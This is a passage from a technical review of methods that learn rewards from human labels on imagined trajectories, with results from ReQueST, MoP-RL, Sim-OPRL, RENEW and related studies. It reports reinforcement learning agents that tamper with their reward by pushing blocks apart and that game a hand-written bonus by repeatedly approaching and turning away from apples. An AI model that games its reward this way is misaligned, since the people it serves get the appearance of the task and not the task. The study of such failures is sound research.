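The reward model consists of four networks that predict the user's label, and each label has a fixed reward. In one task, the rewards are 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the networks' average prediction for a step is 60% good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe, the step's predicted reward is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

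The ideal question would be the one whose answer most improves the final agent. Calculating that is infeasible, because it would mean working out the best policy for every possible answer. ReQueST instead searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here J(τ) scores how informative the trajectory is, and λ sets how strongly the search favours trajectories that the generative model considers likely. Each round uses four versions of J and produces one trajectory for each:

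| Query | What J(τ) measures | What the labels can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | How much the four networks disagree about the labels | Where the reward model lacks data |
| High reward | The sum of the predicted rewards | Behaviour that the reward model overrates |
| Low reward | The same sum with its sign reversed | Whether behaviour that the reward model rates as unsafe really is |
| Novel | How far the states are from those already labelled | Regions that no earlier label covers |

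Suppose an ordinary trajectory has J = 0.2 and log p = −5, and a strange one has J = 0.9 and log p = −50. With λ = 0.01, they score 0.15 and 0.40, so the user sees the strange one. With λ = 0.1, they score −0.3 and −4.1, so the user sees the ordinary one.

### Exposing reward errors before deployment

A search for the highest predicted reward tends to find behaviour that the reward model overrates, for the same reason that the policy with the highest estimated value is usually overvalued. An agent trained on that reward would adopt the behaviour, but in ReQueST the user sees it first and can label it as bad.

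Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a navigation task in which an agent must move across a square to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. The first labels came from a few demonstrations that started in the lower left corner. Steps on the way to the goal were labelled neutral, and steps inside it, farther up and to the right, were labelled good. The reward model extrapolated that going farther in that direction was also good, so the first high-reward queries landed in the upper right corner, well past the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and after a few more rounds the high-reward queries clustered inside the goal. Reward models trained only on labelled real trajectories kept assigning high reward past the goal.

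The queries also help the user decide when to stop labelling. If the uncertain queries still look easy to a person, the reward model has more to learn. If they look like borderline cases, further labels will probably add little.

### What ReQueST achieved with simulated users

The experiments covered three domains, and in each a program labelled every step according to a known reward. The first was classifying handwritten digits, a one-step task. The digits 5 to 9 appeared in the training environment and 0 to 4 in the test. The second was the navigation task, where the agent started in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right, close to the trap, during the test. The third was Car Racing, a video game seen from above, with the same starting conditions in training and testing.

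The baseline methods used labels on real trajectories from the training environment, which one baseline generated by following the current reward model and the other by acting at random. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as theirs. In the navigation task, its reward model detected all the unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap, while the baselines' reward models detected none and their agents had a 75% failure rate.

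The navigation result is less impressive than it sounds because the baselines started far from the trap and rarely came across it, so they had almost no chance to learn about it. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the dynamics for this task by hand, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to any position in the square. The result therefore shows that labels can teach an agent about places it has never visited, but not whether ReQueST works with a faulty dynamics model. When the digit and navigation tests used the same starting conditions as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse.

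ReQueST also needed fewer labels than a version that drew random samples from the generative model, so the search itself was useful. The most useful type of query depended on the task. Removing the low-reward queries hurt most in Car Racing, where the car seldom leaves the road unless steered off it. Uncertain queries were important for the digits and navigation. Novel queries helped with the digits at first but later wasted labels on images that looked much like earlier ones.

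### Realistic or informative queries

Reddy and colleagues varied λ to see how realistic the queries should be. With λ = 0, the search may join states that could never follow one another, while with λ = ∞, every next state must be the one the dynamics model predicts.

In navigation, λ = 0 was essential because it allowed a query to jump straight to the trap. Reddy and colleagues tested only the two extremes there, and they describe the experiment as a sanity check whose outcome they expected. An intermediate value worked best for the digits. In Car Racing, λ = ∞ did best, because training and test conditions were alike and strange queries were therefore of little use. The original search also produced incomprehensible clips of the game even at high values of λ, so they started each query from a real recorded frame.

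Unrealistic queries are therefore worth making mainly when the deployed agent will face situations that are rare in the training environment. A learned dynamics model also has the least data about those situations.

### Real contractors in a 3D environment

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the simulated users with people and the simple games with a first-person 3D arena. The agent's task is to eat three apples. Two lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

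Twenty contractors each explored for eight hours, 160 person-hours in total, and recorded 15,000 trajectories (about 10 million frames) for the dynamics model. The reward model took only 10 person-hours. A contractor spent eight hours sketching reward curves for 500 clips generated from random actions, and two more on 200 clips from a search like ReQueST's, half with high predicted reward and half with low. The finished agent planned by running 128 random 100-step action sequences in the dynamics model. It carried out the first 50 actions of the best sequence, then planned again.

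In the arena without walls, the ReQueST agent ate about two of the three apples. An agent that moved at random ate about one and fell off in roughly half its episodes. The study also trained R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning agent without a dynamics model, on the true reward. R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than R2D2, depending on the arena. Contractors caused all of ReQueST's unsafe events by mistake while exploring, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero.

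A second version of the arena tested whether an agent would tamper with its own reward. It contained two red blocks, and the distance between them determined R2D2's reward. Touching them counted as unsafe. R2D2 pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and barely attempted the task. ReQueST, whose reward came from the contractors' sketches instead of the blocks, was the only method that could do the task. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

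### Which parts mattered and what went wrong

To check whether the dynamics model needed examples of accidents, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recorded trajectory that contained one, retrained the model and collected new sketches. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This is probably because contractors gave the lowest possible score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, so the reward model could learn to penalise going near it without any examples of falls. This works only if there are visible signs of danger before an accident, which there may not be when, for example, a robot drops a porcelain cup onto a stone floor.

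In another test, contractors marked moments as good, unsafe or neutral, as in the original ReQueST, instead of sketching curves. The resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. Sketched curves give information in many more clips because they can rise as the agent approaches an apple.

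The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches. The dynamics model's error kept falling smoothly with more data, but a model trained on 100,000 trajectories still had visible faults. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long imagined trajectories sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The predicted reward then fluctuated with the picture. These results fit the finding by Timor and colleagues that dynamics error falls much more slowly with data than reward error does.

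One failure came from a bonus that the researchers wrote themselves. The sketches measured closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which should happen when the agent eats an apple and it disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, and it could repeat this by turning back. The search for high-reward clips had used the learned reward without the bonus, so it did not favour clips of this behaviour.

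A finished agent could in principle be tested for safety in the dynamics model before deployment, but Rahtz and colleagues found that their model neither stayed coherent for a whole episode nor matched the environment closely enough. They instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent did in the environment itself, and they acknowledge that this would not be possible for a real-world task.

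### Comparing plans instead of labelling steps

ReQueST requires a label on every step and trains the final agent only after it has learned the reward. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) introduces MoP-RL, in which a user instead compares pairs of imagined trajectories. The reward model learns from these preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent acts in the real environment while reward learning is still under way, using the reward learned so far.

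MoP-RL builds its pairs from trajectories generated during planning. The planner samples many action sequences, runs them in the dynamics model and scores them with the current reward model. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats this for several rounds. MoP-RL saves trajectories from every round so that the user can compare weak plans with strong ones, rather than plans that are nearly identical. It uses an ensemble of reward models to choose the pairs whose answers should be most informative. Since the later rounds concentrate on plans with high predicted reward, they can expose behaviour that the reward model overrates, as ReQueST's high-reward queries do.

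Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a leading preference-based method that has no dynamics model. Both first explored without labels, and MoP-RL fitted its dynamics model to the trajectories from this phase. The tasks were a maze, given either as coordinates or as images, and a simulated robot arm that scratches a person's itch:

| Task | Preference labels | Method | Exploration trajectories | Training trajectories | Result |
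|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, images | 1,000 | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Itch scratching | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Average reward −46.1 |
| Itch scratching | 80 | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Average reward −26.9 |

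The success rates come from 16 test episodes each and the rewards from only four. The paper emphasises how few training trajectories MoP-RL needed, but in the coordinate maze it used 1,030 real trajectories in total, compared with 350 for PEBBLE. When several users share one dynamics model and both methods can reuse their exploration phase, MoP-RL needs fewer trajectories than PEBBLE in this maze from the sixth user onwards.

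Liu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate a few imperfect demonstrations, ran the policy in the dynamics model with different amounts of random noise, and trained the reward model to prefer the less noisy trajectories. With two demonstrations, MoP-RL solved the coordinate maze after 18 training trajectories instead of 30. With ten demonstrations, its success rate in the image maze rose from 25% to 69%.

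A program produced all the preference labels, making no mistakes and skipping pairs with nearly equal rewards. It applied the true reward to the states in the imagined trajectories, so the labels contained no information about whether those states would really occur.

### Driving inside the dynamics model

ReQueST's search is slow as well as indirect. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a direct successor, replaces the search with a person who drives inside the dynamics model. In Car Racing, the driver steered through imagined frames with the arrow keys and sometimes left the road on purpose. Ten drives took five minutes. On the same task, ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate a single 50-step trajectory, so the 75 trajectories used for its best model took about four hours.

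Kazantzidis and colleagues had a real person label both sets of trajectories in the same way, to isolate the effect of the driving. The driver's trajectories were more varied and led to a higher average return at every number of labels. However, the difference between the best models was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06, with ten test episodes per model).

After 20 minutes of labelling, all the versions that used comparisons did considerably better than the one that used labels on single steps. In the full method, DROPJ, the labeller also marks whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, the reward model is trained to prefer it with a probability of 1. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1, while a target of 1 keeps pushing the difference up, so safety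 comes to outweigh speed. The car left the road significantly less often than with plain comparisons, but it earned somewhat less return because it slowed down in the bends.

Two people labelled the same 600 pairs, and both skipped 172 of them. Some of these were ambiguous, and others contained hallucinations, such as distorted frames. Both people answered 293 pairs that included an unsafe clip, and they disagreed on only 6 of these. In a version of the game with potholes and other cars, the dynamics model hallucinated more often, so people skipped more pairs and the study needed more comparisons.

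### Correct labels for outcomes that would not happen

People can skip a faulty clip only if they can see that something is wrong with it, and even then the study's instructions may require them to label it. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors that if an apple vanished and then reappeared when the agent backed away, they should treat it as a fresh apple and raise the reward curve again if the agent returned to it. Such a label correctly describes the value of what the clip shows, but an eaten apple does not come back in the real arena. Training on these labels teaches the reward model something true about apples but does not correct the dynamics model's error.

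The same can happen with the hole in the maze wall. A high-reward query would show the agent passing through the wall to the goal, and the user would correctly mark the last step as good. The next round would show much the same trajectory, and the user would be satisfied with the reward model. If the user instead noticed the wall and marked that step as unsafe, the agent would learn to avoid it, and the label would happen to compensate for the faulty dynamics. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses a similar maze to point out that comparisons can also favour the impossible shortcut.

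Asking a person about imagined behaviour can find errors in the reward model, but it finds errors in the dynamics model only if the person can see them. Such labels require the imagined trajectory to end in the same success or failure as the real one would, which *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, calls outcome preservation.

Current video models often lack this property. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared people's judgments of imagined trajectories of two-armed robots with the outcomes in a benchmark simulator. In the baseline model's trajectories, failed grasps often looked like completed tasks. According to the line fitted to that model's results, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. Training the model further to follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9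 to 7.1 percentage points.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested this directly with a robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They took 15 action sequences that had failed on the real arm and had a dynamics model generate a video of each. Three raters who saw only the videos classified them as successful, failed or unclear. A majority judged 8 of the 15 successful, and no rater chose "unclear". The raters agreed closely, so adding more would probably not have corrected the mistake.

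Xu and colleagues then retrained the dynamics model on new data from the real robot, including many failed executions, and this corrected the raters' judgments. When they watched the retrained model's videos of the same 15 sequences, the majority judged none successful. The test was small and covered one task, but it suggests that the raters could recognise a failure once the video showed one.

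## Studies of preference learning from a fixed dataset

A hospital may hold thousands of records of how doctors treated an infection and how the patients' vital signs changed. Nobody may try new treatments on patients just to improve a dynamics model, so the set of real transitions is fixed. Doctors can still compare two courses of treatment and choose the better one, but each comparison takes time.

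MOPO and MOReL work from a fixed dataset but require a known reward, while MoP-RL learns the reward from comparisons but keeps acting in the real environment. Pace and colleagues study the case where neither rewards nor new real data are available. They ask which trajectories people should compare to get a good policy from as few labels as possible.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) proposes a simple method, OPRL, which shows people pairs of recorded trajectories and asks which they prefer. It picks the pairs at random or picks those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. With medical records, OPRL can only ask about treatments that doctors actually gave. Choosing pairs by disagreement may also waste labels, because the reward models might disagree most about which of two disastrous treatments is worse,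 and the answer would not affect the choice of policy.

### How Sim-OPRL chooses its questions

Sim-OPRL, the algorithm that Pace and colleagues propose, asks about imagined trajectories instead:

1. Train five dynamics models on different random samples of the recorded transitions.
2. Train five reward models on different random samples of the preference labels collected so far.
3. For each reward model, train a policy in the dynamics model that maximises that model's reward minus a penalty for uncertain transitions. Each of these policies could be the best one, given what the labels have revealed.
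4. Generate ten imagined trajectories from each policy. Choose two trajectories from different policies for which the reward models disagree most about the person's answer.
5. Ask the person which is better, add the label and return to step 2.
6. When the labels run out, train the final policy with penalties for both uncertain transitions and uncertain rewards.

If one reward model scores trajectory A two points above B and another scores it one point below, the Bradley-Terry formula gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27 that the person chooses A. These probabilities differ by 0.61, so this is a good pair to ask the person to compare. Both trajectories come from policies that at least one reward model rates as best, so the answer is likely to help decide between good policies.

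Step 4 uses deliberate optimism about rewards, since a policy can earn a place in the comparison by being best under a single reward model. The penalty in step 3 is pessimistic about transitions. The final policy is pessimistic about both and maximises the expected sum of

R̂(s, a) − λ_R u_R(s, a) − λ_T u_T(s, a).

Here R̂ is the average prediction of the reward models, and u_R is the largest difference between any two of their predictions. The term u_T is the sum of the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities of the two dynamics models that differ most, multiplied by the highest possible return of a trajectory. The weights λ_R and λ_T set the strength of the penalties.

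Suppose one model predicts a 0.7 chance that a drug will raise a patient's blood pressure and a 0.3 chance that it will leave it unchanged, while another predicts 0.5 for each. The absolute differences add up to 0.4. If the highest possible return is 1 and λ_T is 0.5, the penalty for using the drug is 0.2. If the reward models' predictions range from 0.2 to 0.6 and λ_R is 0.1, the second penalty is 0.04.

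As in MOPO, the penalised return never exceeds the real return if the penalties are large enough. Pace and colleagues prove this for the case where the weights λ_T and λ_R are both 1 and the uncertainty estimates are at least as large as the true errors. In their two smallest test environments, they set λ_T to 0.5 and λ_R to 0.1, so the proof would not apply there even with perfect uncertainty estimates. In the medical simulation, both weights were 1, but the estimates came from ensemble disagreement and may have been smaller than the true errors.

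### Bounds for recorded and simulated questions

Pace and colleagues compare the two kinds of questions through bounds on the return lost by the final policy π̂. Let N_o be the number of recorded transitions and N_p the number of preference labels. If the labels come from recorded trajectories, then with high probability

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H R_max C_T √(c_T L_T / N_o) + 2ακ C_R √(c_R L_R / N_p).

The first term covers errors in the dynamics model. H is the number of steps in an episode, and R_max is the highest possible return. C_T compares the model's error on the states and actions of the best policy with its error on the recorded ones. It is at most 10 if, in every situation, the best policy uses each treatment at most ten times as often as the recorded doctors did. It may be infinite if the doctors never tried a treatment that the best policy needs. L_T grows with the complexity of the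 model family and with the certainty required, and c_T is a constant.

The second term covers errors in the reward, with L_R and c_R in the same roles. The factor κ grows as the link between returns and choices flattens. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, κ is 5.1 if two returns can differ by at most 1, about 150 if the limit is 5, and about 22,000 if it is 10. When one trajectory is far better, people choose it nearly every time, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

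C_R compares uncertainty about labels that involve the best policy with uncertainty about labels on recorded pairs. C_R can be very large because each label concerns a whole trajectory. If doctors chose the best treatment half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one record in a million would follow the best course throughout. The factor α is 1 when pairs are chosen at random and at most 1 when the algorithm picks the most uncertain pairs.

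If the questions use imagined trajectories from Sim-OPRL, the bound becomes

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H R_max C_T √(c_T L_T / N_o) + 2κ √(c_R L_R / N_p).

The factors α and C_R disappear because of how the algorithm chooses its pairs. As long as the algorithm's set of plausible rewards contains the true reward, the candidates in step 3 include the policy that is best under the true reward in the pessimistic dynamics model. The algorithm queries the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain, so comparing this policy with another candidate cannot be more uncertain than the comparisons it queries. Uncertainty on recorded trajectories therefore does not have to be converted into uncertainty on good ones.

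The transition term is the same in both bounds. If errors in the dynamics alone cause a loss of ε_T and the acceptable total loss is ε, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)². With a target of 0.2, raising ε_T from 0.1 to 0.15 quadruples the number of labels.

Sim-OPRL's smaller upper bound does not prove that it always needs fewer labels. The theorem assumes that the true dynamics and reward belong to the model families considered, and that the algorithm can find the best policy for every plausible reward. In practice, Sim-OPRL uses five reward models and five candidate policies, and those candidates may not include the best policy for every plausible reward.

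### How many labels each method needed

Pace and colleagues counted the labels that each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible return, on a scale from 0 to 100. The counts are averages over six runs:

| Environment | OPRL, random recorded pairs | OPRL, uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL, imagined pairs | PbOP, real interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
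| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | Target not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The sepsis simulator has 1,440 possible patient states, based on heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, glucose and diabetes. At each of up to 20 steps, the policy decides whether to give antibiotics, a drug that raises blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. In this simulator, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many labels as OPRL. In the three environments directly above it in the table, Sim-OPRL needed 23% to 30% fewer labels.

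The simulator's true reward function, not a doctor, supplied all the labels. In the sepsis test, it compared the outcomes that the dynamics model had predicted, so it counted a patient as a survivor even when the model had wrongly predicted survival. Under this reward, two imagined patients who both survive have equal returns, so comparing them gives no information about which treatment is better. This may be one reason the sepsis task needed so many labels. The label counts are approximate because the algorithm collected labels in batches of 100.

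Pace and colleagues designed the Star MDP, an environment with five states, to make the advantage of imagined trajectories easy to see. The 40 recorded trajectories follow two routes, and both pass through a state with a negative reward. Comparing the routes therefore reveals little about how bad that state is. A dynamics model can join the start of one route to the end of the other, producing a path that avoids the state. A person can then compare this path with one that goes through it.

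The last column of the table comes from preference-based optimistic planning (PbOP), which runs its candidate policies in the real environment. It adds a bonus for uncertain transitions instead of a penalty and retrains the dynamics model on the resulting transitions. Its lower counts are therefore partly due to new transition data. The original algorithm was impractical to run, so Pace and colleagues simplified how it selects candidate policies, and the original guarantees may not hold for their version.

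### What the records still determine

Pace and colleagues then removed parts of Sim-OPRL in the Star MDP. Returns fell when the final policy ignored uncertainty, because the dynamics model had not learned how to reach one of the states. They also fell when only the imagined queries ignored uncertainty about transitions, because the algorithm used labels on trajectories whose outcomes it could not predict. Choosing any two candidate policies instead of the most informative pair also lowered returns.

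With few recorded transitions, the number of labels needed rose steeply, as the bound predicts. More labels were also needed when the recorded policy was far from the best one. A perfect policy was a poor source of data too, because it always followed the same path and left nothing to compare. The most varied data gave the most accurate models but not always the best policies, because accuracy matters most in the states that a good policy visits.

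HalfCheetah shows the effect of data quality on a larger task:

| Recorded data | Labels needed, OPRL (uncertain pairs) | Labels needed, Sim-OPRL | Score after 30 labels, OPRL | Score after 30 labels, Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71 | 50 | 47 | 49 |
| Medium | 49 | 36 | 63 | 69 |
| Medium-expert | 45 | 30 | 72 | 80 |

After 30 labels, the confidence intervals of the two methods overlap on all three datasets. Changing the data affected scores more than changing the method did, and Sim-OPRL scored 31 points higher with medium-expert data than with random data.

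### Better questions about recorded trajectories

Unlike OPRL, Sim-OPRL uses imagined trajectories and chooses questions that help decide between policies. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also choose questions for this purpose, but they ask only about recorded trajectories, so they need no dynamics model.

OPRIDE trains several reward models and a value function for each. It then looks for the two trajectories whose difference in value varies most across the value functions. Suppose one value function rates trajectory A at 8 and B at 5, while another rates A at 4 and B at 6. The first puts A ahead by 3 and the second puts it behind by 2, so the two differences are 5 apart. If the second function instead rated A at 4 and B at 1, both would put A ahead by 3, and asking which trajectory is better would be useless even though the functions rate each trajectory very differently.

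OPRIDE is also pessimistic when it learns the final policy. Where the value functions disagree most, it uses a smaller discount factor, so uncertain rewards far in the future count for less. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.8, for example, cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to 5.

With ten labels per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, compared with 57.0 for IDRL, the next-best method, and 30.4 for OPRL. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8, compared with 52.8 for IDRL and 27.1 for OPRL.

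Yang and colleagues also varied how questions were chosen while keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. Across seven arm tasks, the average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions on which the reward models disagreed, and 83 with OPRIDE's questions. So a large improvement is possible without imagined trajectories. They did not test Sim-OPRL, so it is unclear how much simulation would add.

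A high return does not always mean that a method has learned a good reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* warns that on some offline benchmarks an agent does well even if every reward is zero. This can happen because offline algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, which may already be good. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, OPRIDE scored 59.1 on a pushing task, and the same offline algorithm with zero rewards scored 57.5. On a football task, OPRIDE scored 45.4 and reversing the true reward gave 44.0. On a sweeping task, though, OPRIDE scored 78.5 and zero rewards gave only 29.0.

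### A reward model that labels its own data

Another way to save labels is to let the reward model produce more of them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, start with 100 preference labels on recorded trajectories and then use a dynamics model to generate more pairs:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the recorded transitions and three reward models on the 100 labels.
2. While the policy is training, run it in the dynamics model to produce pairs of imagined trajectories.
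3. Label each pair with the trajectory that the reward models consider more likely to be preferred.
4. Keep the pair only if the average probability of that label is above a threshold, such as 0.85, and the three models give similar probabilities.
5. Retrain the reward models on the original and generated labels together, and return to step 2.

People never see the imagined trajectories. In the main experiments, the policy learns from recorded transitions rather than imagined ones, and the reward models supply the rewards.

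A reward model trained on labels it generated can become more confident in its mistakes. Suppose all three models have learned to reward a green patch instead of the goal, and each gives a probability of 0.9 that people prefer a trajectory that stays near the patch over another trajectory. The pair passes the filter, which can remove doubtful labels but not confident errors that all three models share. Training then treats the generated label as certain and pushes the probability from 0.9 towards 1, without any new evidence from a person.

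Liu and colleagues account for this problem in a bound on the reward model's expected loss. One term is ηΩ, where η is the share of generated labels that are wrong and Ω is the largest loss on any one pair. Another term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but ηΩ does not. The proof assumes that recorded and generated pairs are independent samples from the same distribution, but in practice the generated pairs depend on the policy, on errors in the dynamics model and on the filter.

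On three robot-hand tasks, the filter raised the accuracy of the generated labels from 85.4% to 87.4%, which left about one in eight wrong. Without the filter, self-labelling made the reward model less accurate than one trained on the 100 original labels alone, and its predictions fell into a narrow range. With the filter, self-labelling did not make the reward model worse.

The effect on policies was mixed. The table shows average scores with two standard offline algorithms, CQL and IQL. People supplied the original labels for the locomotion tasks, and the true reward supplied them for the robot hand:

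| Tasks and algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

LEASE nearly matched the locomotion result for 2,000 labels when used with CQL, but recovered little of the lost performance when used with IQL. On Hopper's medium-expert data, IQL scored 94.3 with 2,000 labels and 55.9 with LEASE, a gap that Liu and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of behaviour in the dataset.

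Some of the improvement in the first row may come from differences in the code. The scores for 2,000 labels come from another research group's implementation, which reached 62.8 on the same tasks with 100 labels. Scores on some of these tasks also hardly depend on reward quality. On Hopper's medium data, that implementation scored 56.6 with 100 labels and 55.6 with 1,000.

LEASE checks whether the reward models are confident about a trajectory, but not whether the trajectory could happen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the dynamics model may affect the reward model, and they leave the quality of generated data to future work.

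### Asking which trajectory is more realistic

In all the methods so far, labels train the reward model and leave the dynamics model unchanged. This can make an impossible shortcut more attractive, because people who judge trajectories by task success may prefer one that goes through a wall. The reward model then learns to favour the states along the shortcut, while the dynamics model still predicts that the agent can pass through the wall. The labels therefore increase the reward that a policy trained on both models receives for trying to go through the wall.

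Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore ask people which trajectory is more realistic and train the dynamics model on the answers. They call this dynamics learning from human feedback. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the summed reward of a trajectory with the logarithm of the probability that the dynamics model gives it. For two single transitions A and B with model probabilities p(A) and p(B), the formula simplifies to

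P(A judged more realistic) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)].

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to passing through the wall and 0.05 to staying in front of it. The predicted chance that a person finds staying more realistic is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. If the person chooses staying, the loss is 2.9, and training makes staying more likely and passing through less likely.

The method needs very many labels. A recorded transition shows exactly what happened next, while a comparison shows only which of two predictions is better, and both may be wrong. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of four small puzzle games from scratch, they used about a million labels to reach an error similar to or lower than that from a thousand recorded transitions. On a 5 × 5 sliding-tile puzzle, the error was much lower with labels (0.01 against 0.66), but in the box-pushing game Sokoban the two errors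 were almost equal.

### Repairing a model with 1,600 labels

Labels are more useful for repairing a model that is already mostly right. RENEW, the algorithm by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, starts from a trained ensemble of dynamics models and finds where its members disagree. It chooses starting states in proportion to the disagreement, takes random actions and generates several possible next states for each. The labeller picks the most realistic one. RENEW trains the models on these choices, measures the disagreement again and collects more labels where they remain uncertain.

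In one test, the models had first learned mazes from 500 recorded transitions per ensemble member. Bhamidipaty and colleagues then compared RENEW with questions about randomly chosen starting states, using 1,600 labels for each. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs:

| Maze size | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
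| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW did best at every size, but an accuracy of 97.2% still leaves room for model exploitation. A 10 × 10 maze has up to 400 combinations of cell and direction, so about 11 could be wrong, and a policy can exploit the model if just one of those errors lets it pass through a wall.

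Random questions can also make a model's predictions less accurate. In Sokoban, 100,000 labels on random starting states raised the prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while the same number chosen by RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on random imagined transitions can overwrite correct predictions.

Choosing uncertain states did not always help. On two simple control tasks with continuous states, random questions worked better than RENEW's when each question offered two candidates. The prediction error on Acrobot was 15.1 with random questions and 18.6 with RENEW. The state spaces were small enough for random questions to cover them, and ensemble disagreement was a less reliable sign of error there. RENEW also does not prioritize questions about a hole in the wall if all the ensemble's members predict it.

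A program that knew the true next state supplied all the labels by picking the candidate closest to it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe this as a diluted form of supervised learning. People would make more mistakes, although they would probably notice an agent passing through a wall. The study also did not measure any policy's return in the real environment. It reports only prediction error, accuracy and ensemble disagreement, and Hansen and Wang's planning tests showed that better predictions do not guarantee better decisions.

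### Why the two methods ask in opposite places

Sim-OPRL avoids transitions where the dynamics model is uncertain, while RENEW seeks them out. Each choice suits the kind of label the method collects. Sim-OPRL collects preferences between imagined outcomes. A doctor's preference between two such outcomes is useful for treatment only if both could really follow from the treatments shown, so labels on impossible outcomes are wasted. RENEW collects judgements of whether a transition is realistic, and these are wasted when the model already predicts the transition correctly.

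Suppose the records contain few diabetic patients who received a drug to raise their blood pressure. Sim-OPRL penalises policies that give such patients the drug, so it seldom asks about those policies. RENEW would show a doctor several predictions of what happens after the drug and ask which is most plausible. Unlike labels about good and bad outcomes, the doctor's answer could reduce the transition term in the bounds by Pace and colleagues. The two approaches could be combined by repairing the dynamics first and then asking about values, but neither study tests this.

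Judgments of realism are also limited when outcomes are random. In the sepsis simulator, the drug brings low blood pressure back to normal in 70% of steps for patients without diabetes. A doctor comparing "back to normal" with "still low" might reasonably choose the first every time because it is more likely. Training on those answers would push the model's probability of a return to normal towards 100%. For the model to settle at 70%, doctors would have to choose the less likely outcome in 30% of comparisons.

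## Tests of whether predicted probabilities match real outcomes

Suppose a dynamics model predicts a 100% chance that a drug will return a patient's blood pressure to normal, when the real chance is 70%. The model has the most likely outcome right, but a policy trained in it will overrate the drug. One patient's outcome isn't enough to detect this error, because blood pressure usually does return to normal. Detecting it requires comparing the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies across many held-out real transitions.

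### Calibration and sharpness

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define calibration for a dynamics model T̂ and transitions (S, A, S′) drawn from some fixed distribution. With discrete states, the model is calibrated if, for every next state s′ and every probability p,

P(S′ = s′ | T̂(s′ | S, A) = p) = p.

When a calibrated model gives a next state s′ a probability of 0.7, s′ should follow in 70% of cases.

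This definition does not work for a continuous quantity, such as the distance a robot moves, because any exact value has a probability of zero. The continuous definition uses quantiles instead. Let F be the model's cumulative distribution function, so that F(y) is the predicted probability of a value no greater than y. The model is calibrated if, for every p,

P(S′ ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p.

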